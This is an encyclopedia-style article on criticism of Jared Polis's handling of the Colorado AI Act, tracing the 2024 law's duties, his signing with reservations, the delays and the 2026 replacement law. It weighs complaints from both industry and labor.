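# Criticism of Jared Polis's handling of the Colorado AI Act

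## What Polis signed, and what he did next

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first broad U.S. state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or a place at a school. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, and the same day asked the legislature to rework it before it took effect. Legislators postponed it once and then replaced it in May 2026, so no company ever had to comply with it. Some critics think Polis should have vetoed the bill, while others think he spent two years weakening and stalling it.

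Polis is a Democrat who made his name as an internet entrepreneur in the late 1990s and served ten years in Congress before Colorado elected him governor in 2018. His second and last term ends in January 2027.

### What the Act required

The bill's main sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate. He had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on matching bills that other states could copy. The Connecticut bill died after the governor there threatened a veto, and Rodriguez went ahead alone. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), the Polis administration was among those who wanted him to settle for a task force instead. The House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate passed it 28 to 7, with final passage on May 8, the last day of the session.

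Nearly all the Act's duties concerned "high-risk" systems. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, at what price or on what terms a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it helped someone make the decision and could change the outcome. Spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers fell outside the Act unless somebody used them to make such a decision or as a substantial factor in one.

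The Act divided duties between developers, the companies that build AI systems, and deployers, the companies or agencies that use them to make decisions. A developer had to give its customers documentation of the kind of data used to train the system, its known limits, how it was tested for discrimination, and how to use and monitor it properly. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If a developer found that a system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

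Deployers had more obligations. Each had to run a risk management program, judged against a recognized standard such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of a system's purpose, data and risk of discrimination, at least once a year and within ninety days of any substantial change. Deployers had to notify people before making decisions about them. If a decision went against someone, the deployer had to provide the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. A deployer with fewer than fifty employees could skip the program and the assessment if it met certain conditions, including that it not train the system on its own data, but it still had to provide the notices and the appeal.

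Beyond these specific duties, the Act imposed a general duty on developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. No state law had created such a duty before, according to *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General.

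A hypothetical case illustrates the contested part of the law. Suppose a Denver furniture chain with 400 employees buys software that ranks job applicants and marks down anyone with gaps in their work history. Women more often take time out to raise children, so as a group they rank lower. One of them applies for a bookkeeping job, and the chain rejects her without anyone reading her application. Nobody at the chain or the software company intended to exclude women.

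Under the Act, the chain would have had to tell her before the decision that software would help make it. After rejecting her, it would have had to explain how much the ranking counted against her, what type of data the ranking used and where that data came from. She could have corrected a wrong date and asked for a person to review the decision. Well before she applied, the chain should have considered in its impact assessment whether marking down gaps would disadvantage women.

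The attorney general could also have sued the chain or the software company without showing that anyone meant to discriminate, and this was the feature people fought over. A company can vouch for its own motives far more easily than for every statistical pattern in a product it bought. But a ranking program has no motives, so a rule against only intentional discrimination would seldom apply to it.

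Still, a bad result alone was not enough to make a company liable. The company also had to have failed to take reasonable care against a risk that it knew of or could reasonably have foreseen, so the Act required fault even though it did not require intent. A company that had followed the Act's requirements and the attorney general's rules started with a presumption in its favor. The word "unlawful" in the definition also seems to have left existing discrimination law to determine which disparities counted.

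Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, by treating a violation as an unfair trade practice. The rejected bookkeeper could not have sued under it, though she could still have brought any claims that other laws gave her. A company had a defense if it had found and fixed the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. These provisions were to take effect on February 1, 2026, more than twenty months after Polis signed the Act.

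### The signing statement

A signing statement is a letter in which a governor explains or qualifies their approval of a bill. Polis addressed his to the General Assembly, Colorado's legislature, and wrote that he was signing "with reservations."

He wrote that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, and objected that this bill instead regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent." Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quotes the passage in full. He encouraged legislators to reexamine the idea "as the law is finalized before it takes effect in 2026." That wording is odd, because the bill had already passed both chambers and he was signing it, and it suggests that he thought of the text as a draft.

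Polis also worried about paperwork, writing that the Act "creates a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in the state, with narrow exceptions for small deployers, as quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. This overstated the Act's reach. One short section covered every AI system meant to interact with consumers, but it required only that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The requirements for documentation, assessments, notices and appeals applied only to high-risk systems, though for those systems "complex" was a reasonable description.

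Polis was also concerned that Colorado was acting alone. He wrote that a patchwork of state rules could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market," and he wanted Congress to pass a law that would preempt, or override, state rules. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes his call for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would give companies a level playing field across state lines. He asked the legislature, if no such law came, to amend the Act to conform with "evidence based findings and recommendations" (letter quoted by the law firm Littler, 2026).

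Polis said the guardrails, the long timeline and the limitations in the final version were "adequate for me to sign this legislation today." Earlier that month, when there was talk of a veto at the Capitol, he had told reporters he was confident that the late start would leave "ample time for any improvements that need to be made," The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. He also hoped that signing would further the conversation about AI regulation, "especially at the national level," according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

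In this approach, which can be called sign-then-revise, a governor signs a bill with a distant start date and asks for changes before then. Polis's letter had no legal force, so the whole Act would take effect as written if the legislature could not agree on a revision.

### The five promises of June 2024

Four weeks later, on June 13, 2024, Polis followed up with an open letter to the technology industry and consumers. Two other people signed it, and their names gave it weight: Phil Weiser, the attorney general, who would have to enforce the Act, and Rodriguez, who had carried it through the Senate. Colorado businesses had told them that a broad definition of AI, together with the duty to disclose in advance, could cost them a great deal and make it harder to raise capital. The three men promised to begin revising the Act at once, ahead of the 2025 session, and to concentrate on five things:

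1. Narrowing the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones, in line with federal measures and with the rules of other states that have large technology sectors.
2. Aiming the regulation at developers of those systems, and away from smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy from others.
3. Moving from disclosure in advance to traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact.
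4. Making clear that a consumer's right of appeal meant a complaint to the attorney general. (Consumers could also go to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission.)
5. Considering other measures to make Colorado as welcoming as possible to innovation, above all for young companies, while still preventing discrimination.

The fifth makes no specific commitment. The first four would have substantially cut back the Act, and the third and fourth would have mattered most to someone like the rejected bookkeeper. She would probably have lost her advance notice. Instead of appealing to the furniture chain and having a person review her application, she would have had to complain to a state office that might not investigate. The signers added that they were open to delaying the Act so that Colorado could stay aligned with other states.

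### From the failed amendment to the replacement

A legislative task force spent the following months looking for common ground between industry and consumer advocates, and found little. Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, only about a week before the 2025 session was due to end on May 7. The bill made large concessions to the companies. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's Historic AI Law Survives Without Delay (So Far)* (2025), it would have removed the duty of reasonable care, redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing discrimination law, and delayed many requirements until January 2027. It would also have raised the size limit for the small-deployer exemption from 50 employees to 500 for the first two years, but kept impact assessments.

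The bill had its hearing on May 5, 2025. The Colorado Technology Association testified against it, the state labor federation was neutral, and the bankers' association and the industry group TechNet asked for amendments. Rodriguez then moved to kill his own bill by postponing it indefinitely, and the committee agreed 5 to 2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025).

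The news seems to have surprised Polis. "I don't have an update on it yet," he told The Colorado Sun (2025) that afternoon. Later that day he sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the Act until January 2027. Weiser signed this one too, as did Denver's mayor, US Senator Michael Bennet and two members of the US House, all Democrats. On May 6 House Democrats tried and failed to attach a delay to an unrelated bill, and the session ended the next day with the Act unchanged.

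Polis also supported the federal moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years (Reason Foundation, *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*).

On August 6, 2025, Polis called the legislature back for a special session starting August 21. Its main business was a projected state deficit of $783 million, which he blamed on that summer's federal tax law. A special session in Colorado can take up only subjects the governor lists, and Polis included AI. He presented the Act partly as another cost to the state. Polis (2025), in *Call for the First Extraordinary Session of the Seventy-Fifth General Assembly*, estimated that state agencies would spend close to $5 million a year to implement it. He asked legislators to make the requirements simpler and cheaper, and to consider allowing more time.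 "We want to make sure this is settled sooner rather than later," he said at an August 6 press conference, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Gov. Polis Orders Legislature Back to Change AI Law* (2025).

A deal to rewrite the act collapsed during the session over who would be liable. On August 26 legislators instead passed SB 25B-004, which only delayed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis, who had asked in May for an eleven-month delay, signed the five-month one on August 28.

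In October 2025, Polis tried a different approach and convened his own working group, with members from technology companies, other businesses, schools, hospitals, labor groups and consumer organizations. The group met privately. Venture capitalist Adam Burrows and Sam Gilman of the nonprofit Community Economic Defense Project carried messages between the two sides, and Burrows estimated that liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours, according to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026).

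The group published its proposal on March 17, 2026, and Polis endorsed it that day, describing it as a unanimous agreement. But Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 Act, told Colorado Capitol News Alliance (2026) that there were "many caveats to their 'yes' votes."

A federal judge put enforcement of the Act on hold before the legislature changed the law. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, had sued to block the Act, and Weiser joined it in asking for the hold while the case went on. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the order to April 27, 2026, about two months before the Act was to take effect.

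On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the replacement law, SB 26-189, which Rodriguez also sponsored. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Rodriguez calling the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time." Under the new law, the bookkeeper would still get advance notice, an explanation within thirty days of a rejection, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable." The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the start date as January 1, 2027, unless xAI wins an injunction first. That date is less than two weeks before Polis leaves office.

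## The complaint that he should have vetoed it

Several trade groups asked Polis to veto the bill before he signed it in May 2024, and some free-market commentators still blame him for not doing so. A veto would have spared Colorado the two years of revision.

### Who asked for a veto

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Polis on May 7, the day before final passage, and urged him to veto the bill "should it come before you." It mainly complained that legislators had rushed and that nobody had first worked out which harms existing law failed to cover. It also feared that lawsuits and the cost of following a different law in each state would lead small businesses to give up AI tools that help them compete with larger ones.

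Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, also asked for a veto on May 10. It argued that the disclosure rules would give competitors valuable business information. It wanted Colorado to strengthen its existing civil rights laws instead, so that the same rules would cover discrimination by software and by people. The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill* reports that the Consumer Technology Association asked for a veto too.

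Two Colorado groups opposed the bill, though neither seems to have explicitly asked for a veto. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, wrote to Polis the day before he signed it. The association thought the bill's definition of AI could describe all software. It also expected people to appeal any decision they disliked, since they couldn't know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them. Members of the Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group had testified against the bill, and its founder, Dan Murray, told The Colorado Sun they were "disappointed it was passed and signed."

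Most of this criticism was of the bill and the legislature's haste. It became criticism of Polis only when he signed, and the trade groups did not keep it up for long. A week later, on May 24, sixteen industry groups used AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) to thank him for his concerns and offer to work on amendments. The groups, which included Chamber of Progress and the Rocky Mountain group, also warned that a late start date would not reduce the risk to businesses. A year later, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) thanked Polis for trying to delay the Act. In *Revisiting Colorado's AI Law*, Michael Mandel (2025) feared that the Act could "paralyze" the state's technology-driven growth, but wholeheartedly backed Polis's efforts.

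Trade groups have good reason to stay friendly with a governor who has more than two years left in office, so their thanks don't show that they had come to think he was right to sign.

### The case against signing

In *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation*, Will Rinehart (2024) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "a shame" that Polis didn't veto the bill. Rinehart ranks Polis among the few leaders who truly understand technology regulation. He agreed with the objections in the signing statement and was sad that Polis had not fought the bill.

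Jon Caldara (2025), president of the Independence Institute in Denver, was harsher. In *Special session a chance to fix artificial intelligence mistake*, published in Complete Colorado, he proposed an epitaph for Polis: "He knew better, but would not stand up to his own party." Days later Americans for Tax Reform, a national anti-tax group, called Polis's decision to sign the act "baffling" and compared him unfavorably with California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

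Put together with what other critics have added since, the argument runs like this:

1. Polis himself thought the Act was harmful, so signing it was inconsistent.
2. He could have stopped it, as other governors stopped AI bills in their states.
3. He signed because he would not oppose his own party.
4. The Act damaged Colorado's economy before it even took effect.

### What Polis thought of the bill

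Besides Polis's worries about paperwork, critics can point to his claim in the signing statement that protecting people from discrimination by AI was "better considered and applied by the federal government," which Caldara quotes. That objection applies to any state law on the subject, so no amendment could have fully met it. The Gazette reported that Michael McReynolds of the Governor's Office of Information Technology also had doubts, saying the bill's measures "may not be feasible or effective."

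But the critics make his position sound firmer than it was. Polis wrote that he was concerned about the impact the law "may have" on the industry, while Caldara claimed Polis knew it was "an economy killer." Americans for Tax Reform also exaggerated what Polis had approved. It claimed that trial lawyers would need to prove only a disparate impact, but only the attorney general could sue, and a company that had taken reasonable care was not liable.

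Polis said he signed the bill, despite thinking it was flawed, because he expected legislators to fix it in time. With more than twenty months left, that was at least a coherent reason, though it depended on the legislature acting.

It is less clear why Polis didn't veto the Act and negotiate a new bill. On the day he signed it, he vetoed three labor bills, and his spokesperson then said he was open to negotiating a compromise on them before the 2025 session. He could have made the same offer on AI, without a law in place during the talks. One possible explanation is that the AI bill's sponsors had been more accommodating. Polis's office said legislators had rejected its requests to improve the labor bills, while the sixteen industry groups acknowledged that the AI bill's sponsors had made some improvements.

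Some technology companies also liked the bill. Workday, which sells human resources software, congratulated Polis on an approach that "balances both trust and innovation," though it agreed that the bill needed work before taking effect. But Workday was not a neutral judge. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun that the bill originated in "model legislation written by an HR tech company." Workday said it had engaged with legislators in Connecticut and other states, but not in Colorado. A large vendor can also handle paperwork that would overwhelm a start-up, so Workday's approval does little to ease the worry about small firms.

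### What other governors did

Polis had the power to stop the bill. In Colorado a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing, so he had to veto it by June 7 or accept it. A veto would have been final, because legislators can override one only while in session and they had adjourned on May 8. Even in session they would have struggled to override it, because that takes two thirds of each chamber, or 44 votes in the 65-seat House, where the bill had passed with 41.

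Americans for Tax Reform wrote that Newsom "had the courage to veto" California's SB 1047. That bill covered the safety of the most powerful AI models, a different subject from Colorado's law, and Newsom acted later than Polis. The trade groups SIIA and CTA were still asking him for the veto in *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) on August 30, 2024, fifteen weeks after Polis signed. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill much closer to Colorado's in March 2025. But Youngkin is a Republican, and rejecting a Democratic legislature's bill took less courage than rejecting one from his own party would have.

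Connecticut's example makes Polis's decision harder to defend. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, used a veto threat to stop the companion to Colorado's bill after it had passed the state Senate. "I'm not convinced you want Connecticut to be the first one to do it," he said, as quoted by Rinehart. Polis had much the same worry in the same weeks, but he told reporters he was comfortable with Colorado's bill.

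Lamont's threat also meant that the Colorado bill would no longer give companies one standard in both states, because its companion bill was dead. Polis knew this for more than a week before he signed.

A veto might not have settled the matter. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lists Virginia and Connecticut among the states that have since passed AI laws. Rodriguez would still have been majority leader in 2025 and could have tried again.

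### His record of vetoing Democratic bills

Caldara says Polis signed the bill because he "can't veto much of anything." Democrats have controlled both chambers throughout Polis's time as governor, so nearly every bill he vetoes is one his own party's majority passed. The Journal's *Gov. Polis vetoes 11 bills, a personal record* (2025) gives the totals up to 2025, and Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) gives the last total.

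| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 12 |

In total, Polis vetoed 54 bills and signed 3,713, or about one veto for every seventy bills signed. Caldara is right that his vetoes are rare. But Caldara was writing a few months after Polis set a personal record for vetoes, and the bills he vetoed were often ones his party cared about.

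The vetoes of May 17, 2024 are the best evidence, because Polis issued them the same day he signed the AI Act. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he issued six of them at 6:20 that evening. One of the three vetoed labor bills would have made general contractors liable for wages their subcontractors failed to pay. Another would have stopped employers from punishing workers who skipped company meetings about politics or religion. The third would have barred school districts from spending federal money on heating and cooling contractors without state certification.

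The following Thursday about 200 people gathered at the Capitol and shouted "Shame on Polis!" The state party chairman came, and so did the majority leaders of both chambers, including Rodriguez, whose AI bill Polis had just signed. Polis had brought the protest on himself by defying his party, which shows that he could stand up to it.

He was also willing to veto Democrats' technology bills. In 2025 he vetoed a ban on using algorithms to set rents and a bill requiring a licensed driver in commercial self-driving vehicles. By Axios' count, he sided with the technology industry in at least five of his 2026 vetoes. One of them blocked limits on using AI to set prices and wages. The US Chamber had requested that veto in a May 2026 letter by Michael Richards, *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026), because it considered the bill too broad. Polis gave the same reason. The Chamber had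 also asked him to veto the AI Act two years earlier, but he signed it.

Polis may have grown bolder as his last term ran out, so the later vetoes are weaker evidence of his motives in 2024. A narrower version of Caldara's claim could still be true. After enraging the unions, Polis may not have wanted a fight with the Senate majority leader on the same day. But Caldara offers no evidence for this, and Polis's explanation, that there was time to fix the bill, fits the facts at least as well.

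### The economic damage

Critics often cite a study that the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise research group, published just before the special session. Its main estimate was a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. The institute assumed that complying with the Act would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance, housing and health care, and ran that increase through a model of the state economy. It chose the 1% figure to illustrate what a small burden might do, rather than measuring it.

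The institute's other big figure, 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion of output lost through the technology sector, is shakier. The institute's own minimum case was a loss of 328 jobs. The larger figure is based on research on the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, which found that the average venture capital deal raised 39.6% less money after the law took effect. When the institute applied this drop to the growth of venture capital in Colorado, it got a loss of 764 jobs. It then cut the technology sector's whole contribution to growth by about the same percentage, which made the loss about forty times as large. The European finding doesn't support that step, because it concerns the size of venture deals and not everything an industry produces.

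The study also mostly left out the Act's effects on consumers, including any benefit to people like the rejected bookkeeper. All its figures are for 2030 and assume the Act had taken effect, so they don't measure any damage done beforehand. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber still cited the study, writing that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity." This presents an assumption about costs as a finding about output. He then extrapolated it to as many as 713,000 jobs nationwide.

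*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) uses California's official cost estimate for its own rule on automated decisions. The estimate assumes that a programmer needs 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, which comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business in the first year, and 15% to 30% of that in later years. California's rule differs from Colorado's in letting people opt out of automated decisions, but Rinehart thought the estimate gave a lower bound for similar laws. He also called such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and said the costs might be justified.

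For the Denver furniture chain with 400 employees, this would be $55 to $82 per employee in the first year. Companies spend an average of $2,810 per employee a year on human resources, according to figures the Common Sense Institute cites, so the chain could probably afford it. But a company with 60 employees, just too big for the Act's small-deployer exemption, would pay $365 to $547 per employee if the work took as long. So even if the statewide totals are unsound, the complaint about small businesses has some merit.

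These are all forecasts. Critics cited Palantir, the data analysis company, as an example of harm that had already happened. It announced on February 17, 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. Palantir was Colorado's largest public company, and Polis said nobody had told him about the move beforehand. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that he believed as many as 600 people worked for the company in the state, directly or indirectly.

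Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute wrote in Complete Colorado's *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026) that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move." Her evidence is a sentence about the Act in the company's annual report. Palantir listed the Act there among many risks to its business, alongside the European Union's AI law and legislation in California, Utah and Texas, and warned that complying with such laws could be "difficult, onerous, and costly." It did not connect any of them to the move. Moving its headquarters would not in itself have exempted Palantir from the Act, which covered companies doing business in Colorado wherever they were based.

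Palantir did not answer questions about its motives from the Miami Herald (2026), which noted that Florida has tougher protest laws than Colorado. Denver activists had been protesting the company's work for federal immigration authorities and celebrated its departure as a win. The protests are no better proven as the reason Palantir left than the AI Act is.

*Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, argues more broadly that the Act set off an exodus of technology companies. The state chamber of commerce has counted 98 companies, with 13,607 jobs, that left Colorado or passed it over. But its count starts in 2019, five years before Polis signed the Act, and the chamber mainly blames environmental and labor rules, according to Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026). Some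 entries have little to do with Colorado's laws. The Colorado Sun found that one was a solar manufacturer that dropped its plans for a plant after a major customer went bankrupt. The Polis administration replied that 160 companies had chosen Colorado over the same period under a state tax credit, with nearly 43,000 jobs projected.

Colorado did lose 11,700 jobs in 2025, its first annual loss since 2010 outside the pandemic, and the Act may well have put some investors off. In April 2026, 230 business and technology leaders, many of whom had opposed the Act, sent legislators an open letter about the state's decline. Polis signed it too. The leaders' usual spokesman, the telecom founder Dan Caruso, also blamed housing restrictions and the way the state and its cities are run, and described the effect as cumulative, so it is hard to say how much of the damage, if any, the Act caused.

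## The complaint that he weakened and stalled the law

Labor unions, consumer advocates and some Democratic legislators think Colorado needed the Act, and they accuse Polis of helping the technology industry delay it and then weaken it. They also object to his support for the federal moratorium, which would have blocked the Act.

### Who blames Polis

The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, blames Polis most directly. Kjersten Forseth, writing for the federation in *Fighting against AI Discrimination and Overreach at the State Capitol* (2025), claimed that he added AI to a budget session because he wanted to "significantly erode" protections for workers and consumers or repeal them completely. Forseth also blamed Google, Amazon, Workday and the state and national chambers of commerce, which "came out swinging" against a compromise that the unions had accepted.

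Serena Oduro, the policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, mostly blames business and technology lobbyists in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025). She also faults Polis for echoing their warnings about innovation and for supporting the moratorium. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, criticizes him for the moratorium too, but its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) attributes the weaker law to the legislature.

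Titone, the Act's House sponsor, blames the technology companies. "They don't want to be responsible," she said after talks failed in August 2025, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, thinks the replacement law is far too weak, and he criticized Polis by name over a veto in June 2026.

The ACLU, a civil rights group, backed Rodriguez's bill in the 2025 special session and called a rival proposal the "Big Tech Immunity Act," according to Colorado Politics' *AI regulation, taxes* (2025). That criticism applied more to the industry's allies in the legislature than to Polis. Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether he supported the rival bill.

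In *The big winner of the special session?*, Vince Bzdek (2025), executive editor of The Gazette, found it unusual for business interests to have so much clout in a Democratic state. He gave Polis much of the credit, because the governor had vetoed several technology bills and helped kill another by warning that he might veto it.

### Titone's case against delay

Titone thought companies would use any extra time to get rid of the Act. She acted on that belief on May 6, 2025, the day after Rodriguez shelved his amending bill and Polis asked for a delay until January 2027.

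At about 10:30 that night Representative William Lindstedt, also a Democrat, moved to attach the delay to a bill about the attorney general's office. The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight because the session ended the next day. Titone talked for most of an hour and proposed several amendments. House leaders then forced a vote, which Lindstedt won, but Titone and Representative Yara Zokaie offered more amendments. Titone was still discussing one of them at midnight, so the bill died.

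She argued that companies had had plenty of time to prepare, and that if they got more, "they're going to try to repeal the law." The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) recounts both the filibuster and her argument.

A year later the legislature did repeal the Act, so Titone was right about the outcome, but it's less clear that delay was the cause. By then xAI and the US Justice Department were fighting the Act in court, and legislators could have rewritten it even if it had taken effect on time. Still, delay probably made repeal easier, because nobody had yet used the Act to correct a record or appeal a rejection, and people weren't losing a right they were used to having.

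Rodriguez, not Polis, ended the attempt to amend the Act that spring. He had negotiated the amending bill with both sides and dropped it when they could not agree. Dropping it did not stall the Act, because the February 2026 start date stayed in place while Polis was asking for more time.

### The special session

In May, Polis said he would not call a special session for the AI law alone, but would include it if legislators had to return for other reasons. He expected such a session to focus on delaying the Act rather than making complicated changes to it, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). By July, Trump's tax law had made a special session on the budget likely. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) described this as a chance for Polis to weaken the Act.

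Rodriguez did not want AI on the agenda. "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session," he said, as quoted by The Colorado Sun (2025). He had been ready to negotiate all summer and pass something in the 2026 session.

Forseth was right that Polis chose to bring up AI and wanted a lighter law. The claim that Polis might have wanted complete repeal is harder to support, because his formal call asked for simpler and cheaper requirements and perhaps more time, and he told Axios that he wanted "to prevent discrimination from any source."

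The session began with two main proposals. Rodriguez and Titone sponsored the AI Sunshine Act, or SB 4, which would have simplified the 2024 law and moved some of the burden from deployers to developers. A coalition of the AFL-CIO and about fifty other organizations backed it. Ibotta, a Denver shopping app, and a group of AI companies supported the rival bill, HB 1008. That bill originally relied on existing civil rights and consumer protection laws, but on the second day its sponsors reduced it to a delay of the 2024 law until October 2026.

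SB 4 stalled in a Senate committee. On August 23, Rodriguez removed Jeff Bridges, a Democrat who might have voted no, from the committee and added two progressives who promised to vote yes. The Colorado Sun called this "an extraordinary move." Rodriguez said he was still negotiating with the governor's office and the technology industry.

### Who broke the August deal

By Sunday night, leading Democrats were telling colleagues they had the framework of a deal. It fell apart on Monday morning over joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect full damages from any one responsible party. If hiring software discriminated against the bookkeeper, the software company could have had to pay the furniture chain's share of the damages as well as its own.

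Rodriguez blamed the technology industry. He told the Senate that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had reached a compromise, but that the industry had decided "overnight" it would rather go back to the 2024 law. Titone said the companies had wanted too much influence over the drafting, and she took her name off the bill.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the proposed deal "fell short," and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful," according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025).

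Michael Simon's account in *Colorado's AI Act* (2025) puts some of the blame on Rodriguez. Simon supports the Act, but reports that the liability provision originally had safe harbors, which are conditions under which a company would be protected, and that Rodriguez removed them during debate on the Senate floor. When the companies objected, he tried to withdraw the liability amendment, but it was too late.

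If Simon is right, the companies had a better reason for walking away than suddenly changing their minds. But The Colorado Sun's report on the collapse does not mention the safe harbors, so this detail rests on Simon's account.

Critics often point to the number of lobbyists who worked on Rodriguez's bill. Axios counted roughly 150, working for more than 100 companies and organizations, in a state with only 100 legislators. Bzdek overstates the technology industry's share by attributing all 150 to it, since the clients included major health care companies. The figure still helps explain why Senator Julie Gonzales complained of "the stunning brunt of AI leverage."

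None of these accounts describes Polis as breaking the deal. The Colorado Sun reported that he and technology leaders had hoped for a delay, and Sara Wilson (2025), in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*, quoted his spokesperson welcoming "the additional time." Rodriguez wrote the delay into SB 4 himself. The House passed the bill 48 to 14 and the Senate passed it 29 to 3. Democrats cast all but two of the no votes.

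The charge of stalling is partly fair, because Polis asked for a delay in May and created the opportunity for one in August. But both sides' bills had included some delay before the deal collapsed, and the legislature could have refused to pass a delay.

### His support for the federal moratorium

The US House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI, so it would have blocked Colorado's Act before it took effect. Polis supported the moratorium, though his office said he would have preferred a shorter one.

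Polis's spokesperson, Shelby Weiman, told KUNC that Polis wanted to preempt state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out." His office also told Reason Foundation (2025), a libertarian think tank, that a patchwork of state laws would leave consumers worse off. Reason Foundation was sympathetic, noting that Polis had made the same argument in his signing statement and warning that start-ups would have to track hundreds of bills across the country.

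Weiser and 39 other state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, which Weiser called "irresponsible." Titone called it "crazy" and argued that states often develop policies that others, including the federal government, later copy.

Polis and Weiser disagreed less than it seemed. In a later letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Weiser agreed that differing state rules could be costly and that Colorado's law had "much room for improvement." He would have accepted a federal law that overrode state rules, provided it was strong and state attorneys general could enforce it. But he wanted Congress to pass that law before it stopped the states from acting, while Polis was willing to stop them first.

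Weiser had the better argument for anyone worried about discrimination. Polis had asked for federal protections since 2024, so he was being consistent, but the moratorium contained none. If Congress had failed to agree on a law, as it had before, the bookkeeper would have had no state or federal rules written for AI. Companies already free of state rules would also have had less reason to push for a federal law.

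The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July 2025, so Polis's support for it did the Act no direct harm.

### What the replacement law removed

The strongest evidence that the Act was weakened is the text of the two laws. The table compares the 2024 Act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), both as published by the Colorado General Assembly.

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement law |
|---|---|---|
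| Reasonable care | Developers and deployers had to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk management program | Deployers had to run one | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployers had to complete one every year and after major changes | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Developers had 90 days to report discrimination they discovered | None |
| Developer's documentation | Had to cover discrimination risks and testing | Must cover intended uses, training data and known risks, but not discrimination testing |
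| Notice before a decision | Deployers had to notify the person and describe the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of a rejection | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | The system's role, within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
| Correction | The person could correct wrong personal data | Same, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
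| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

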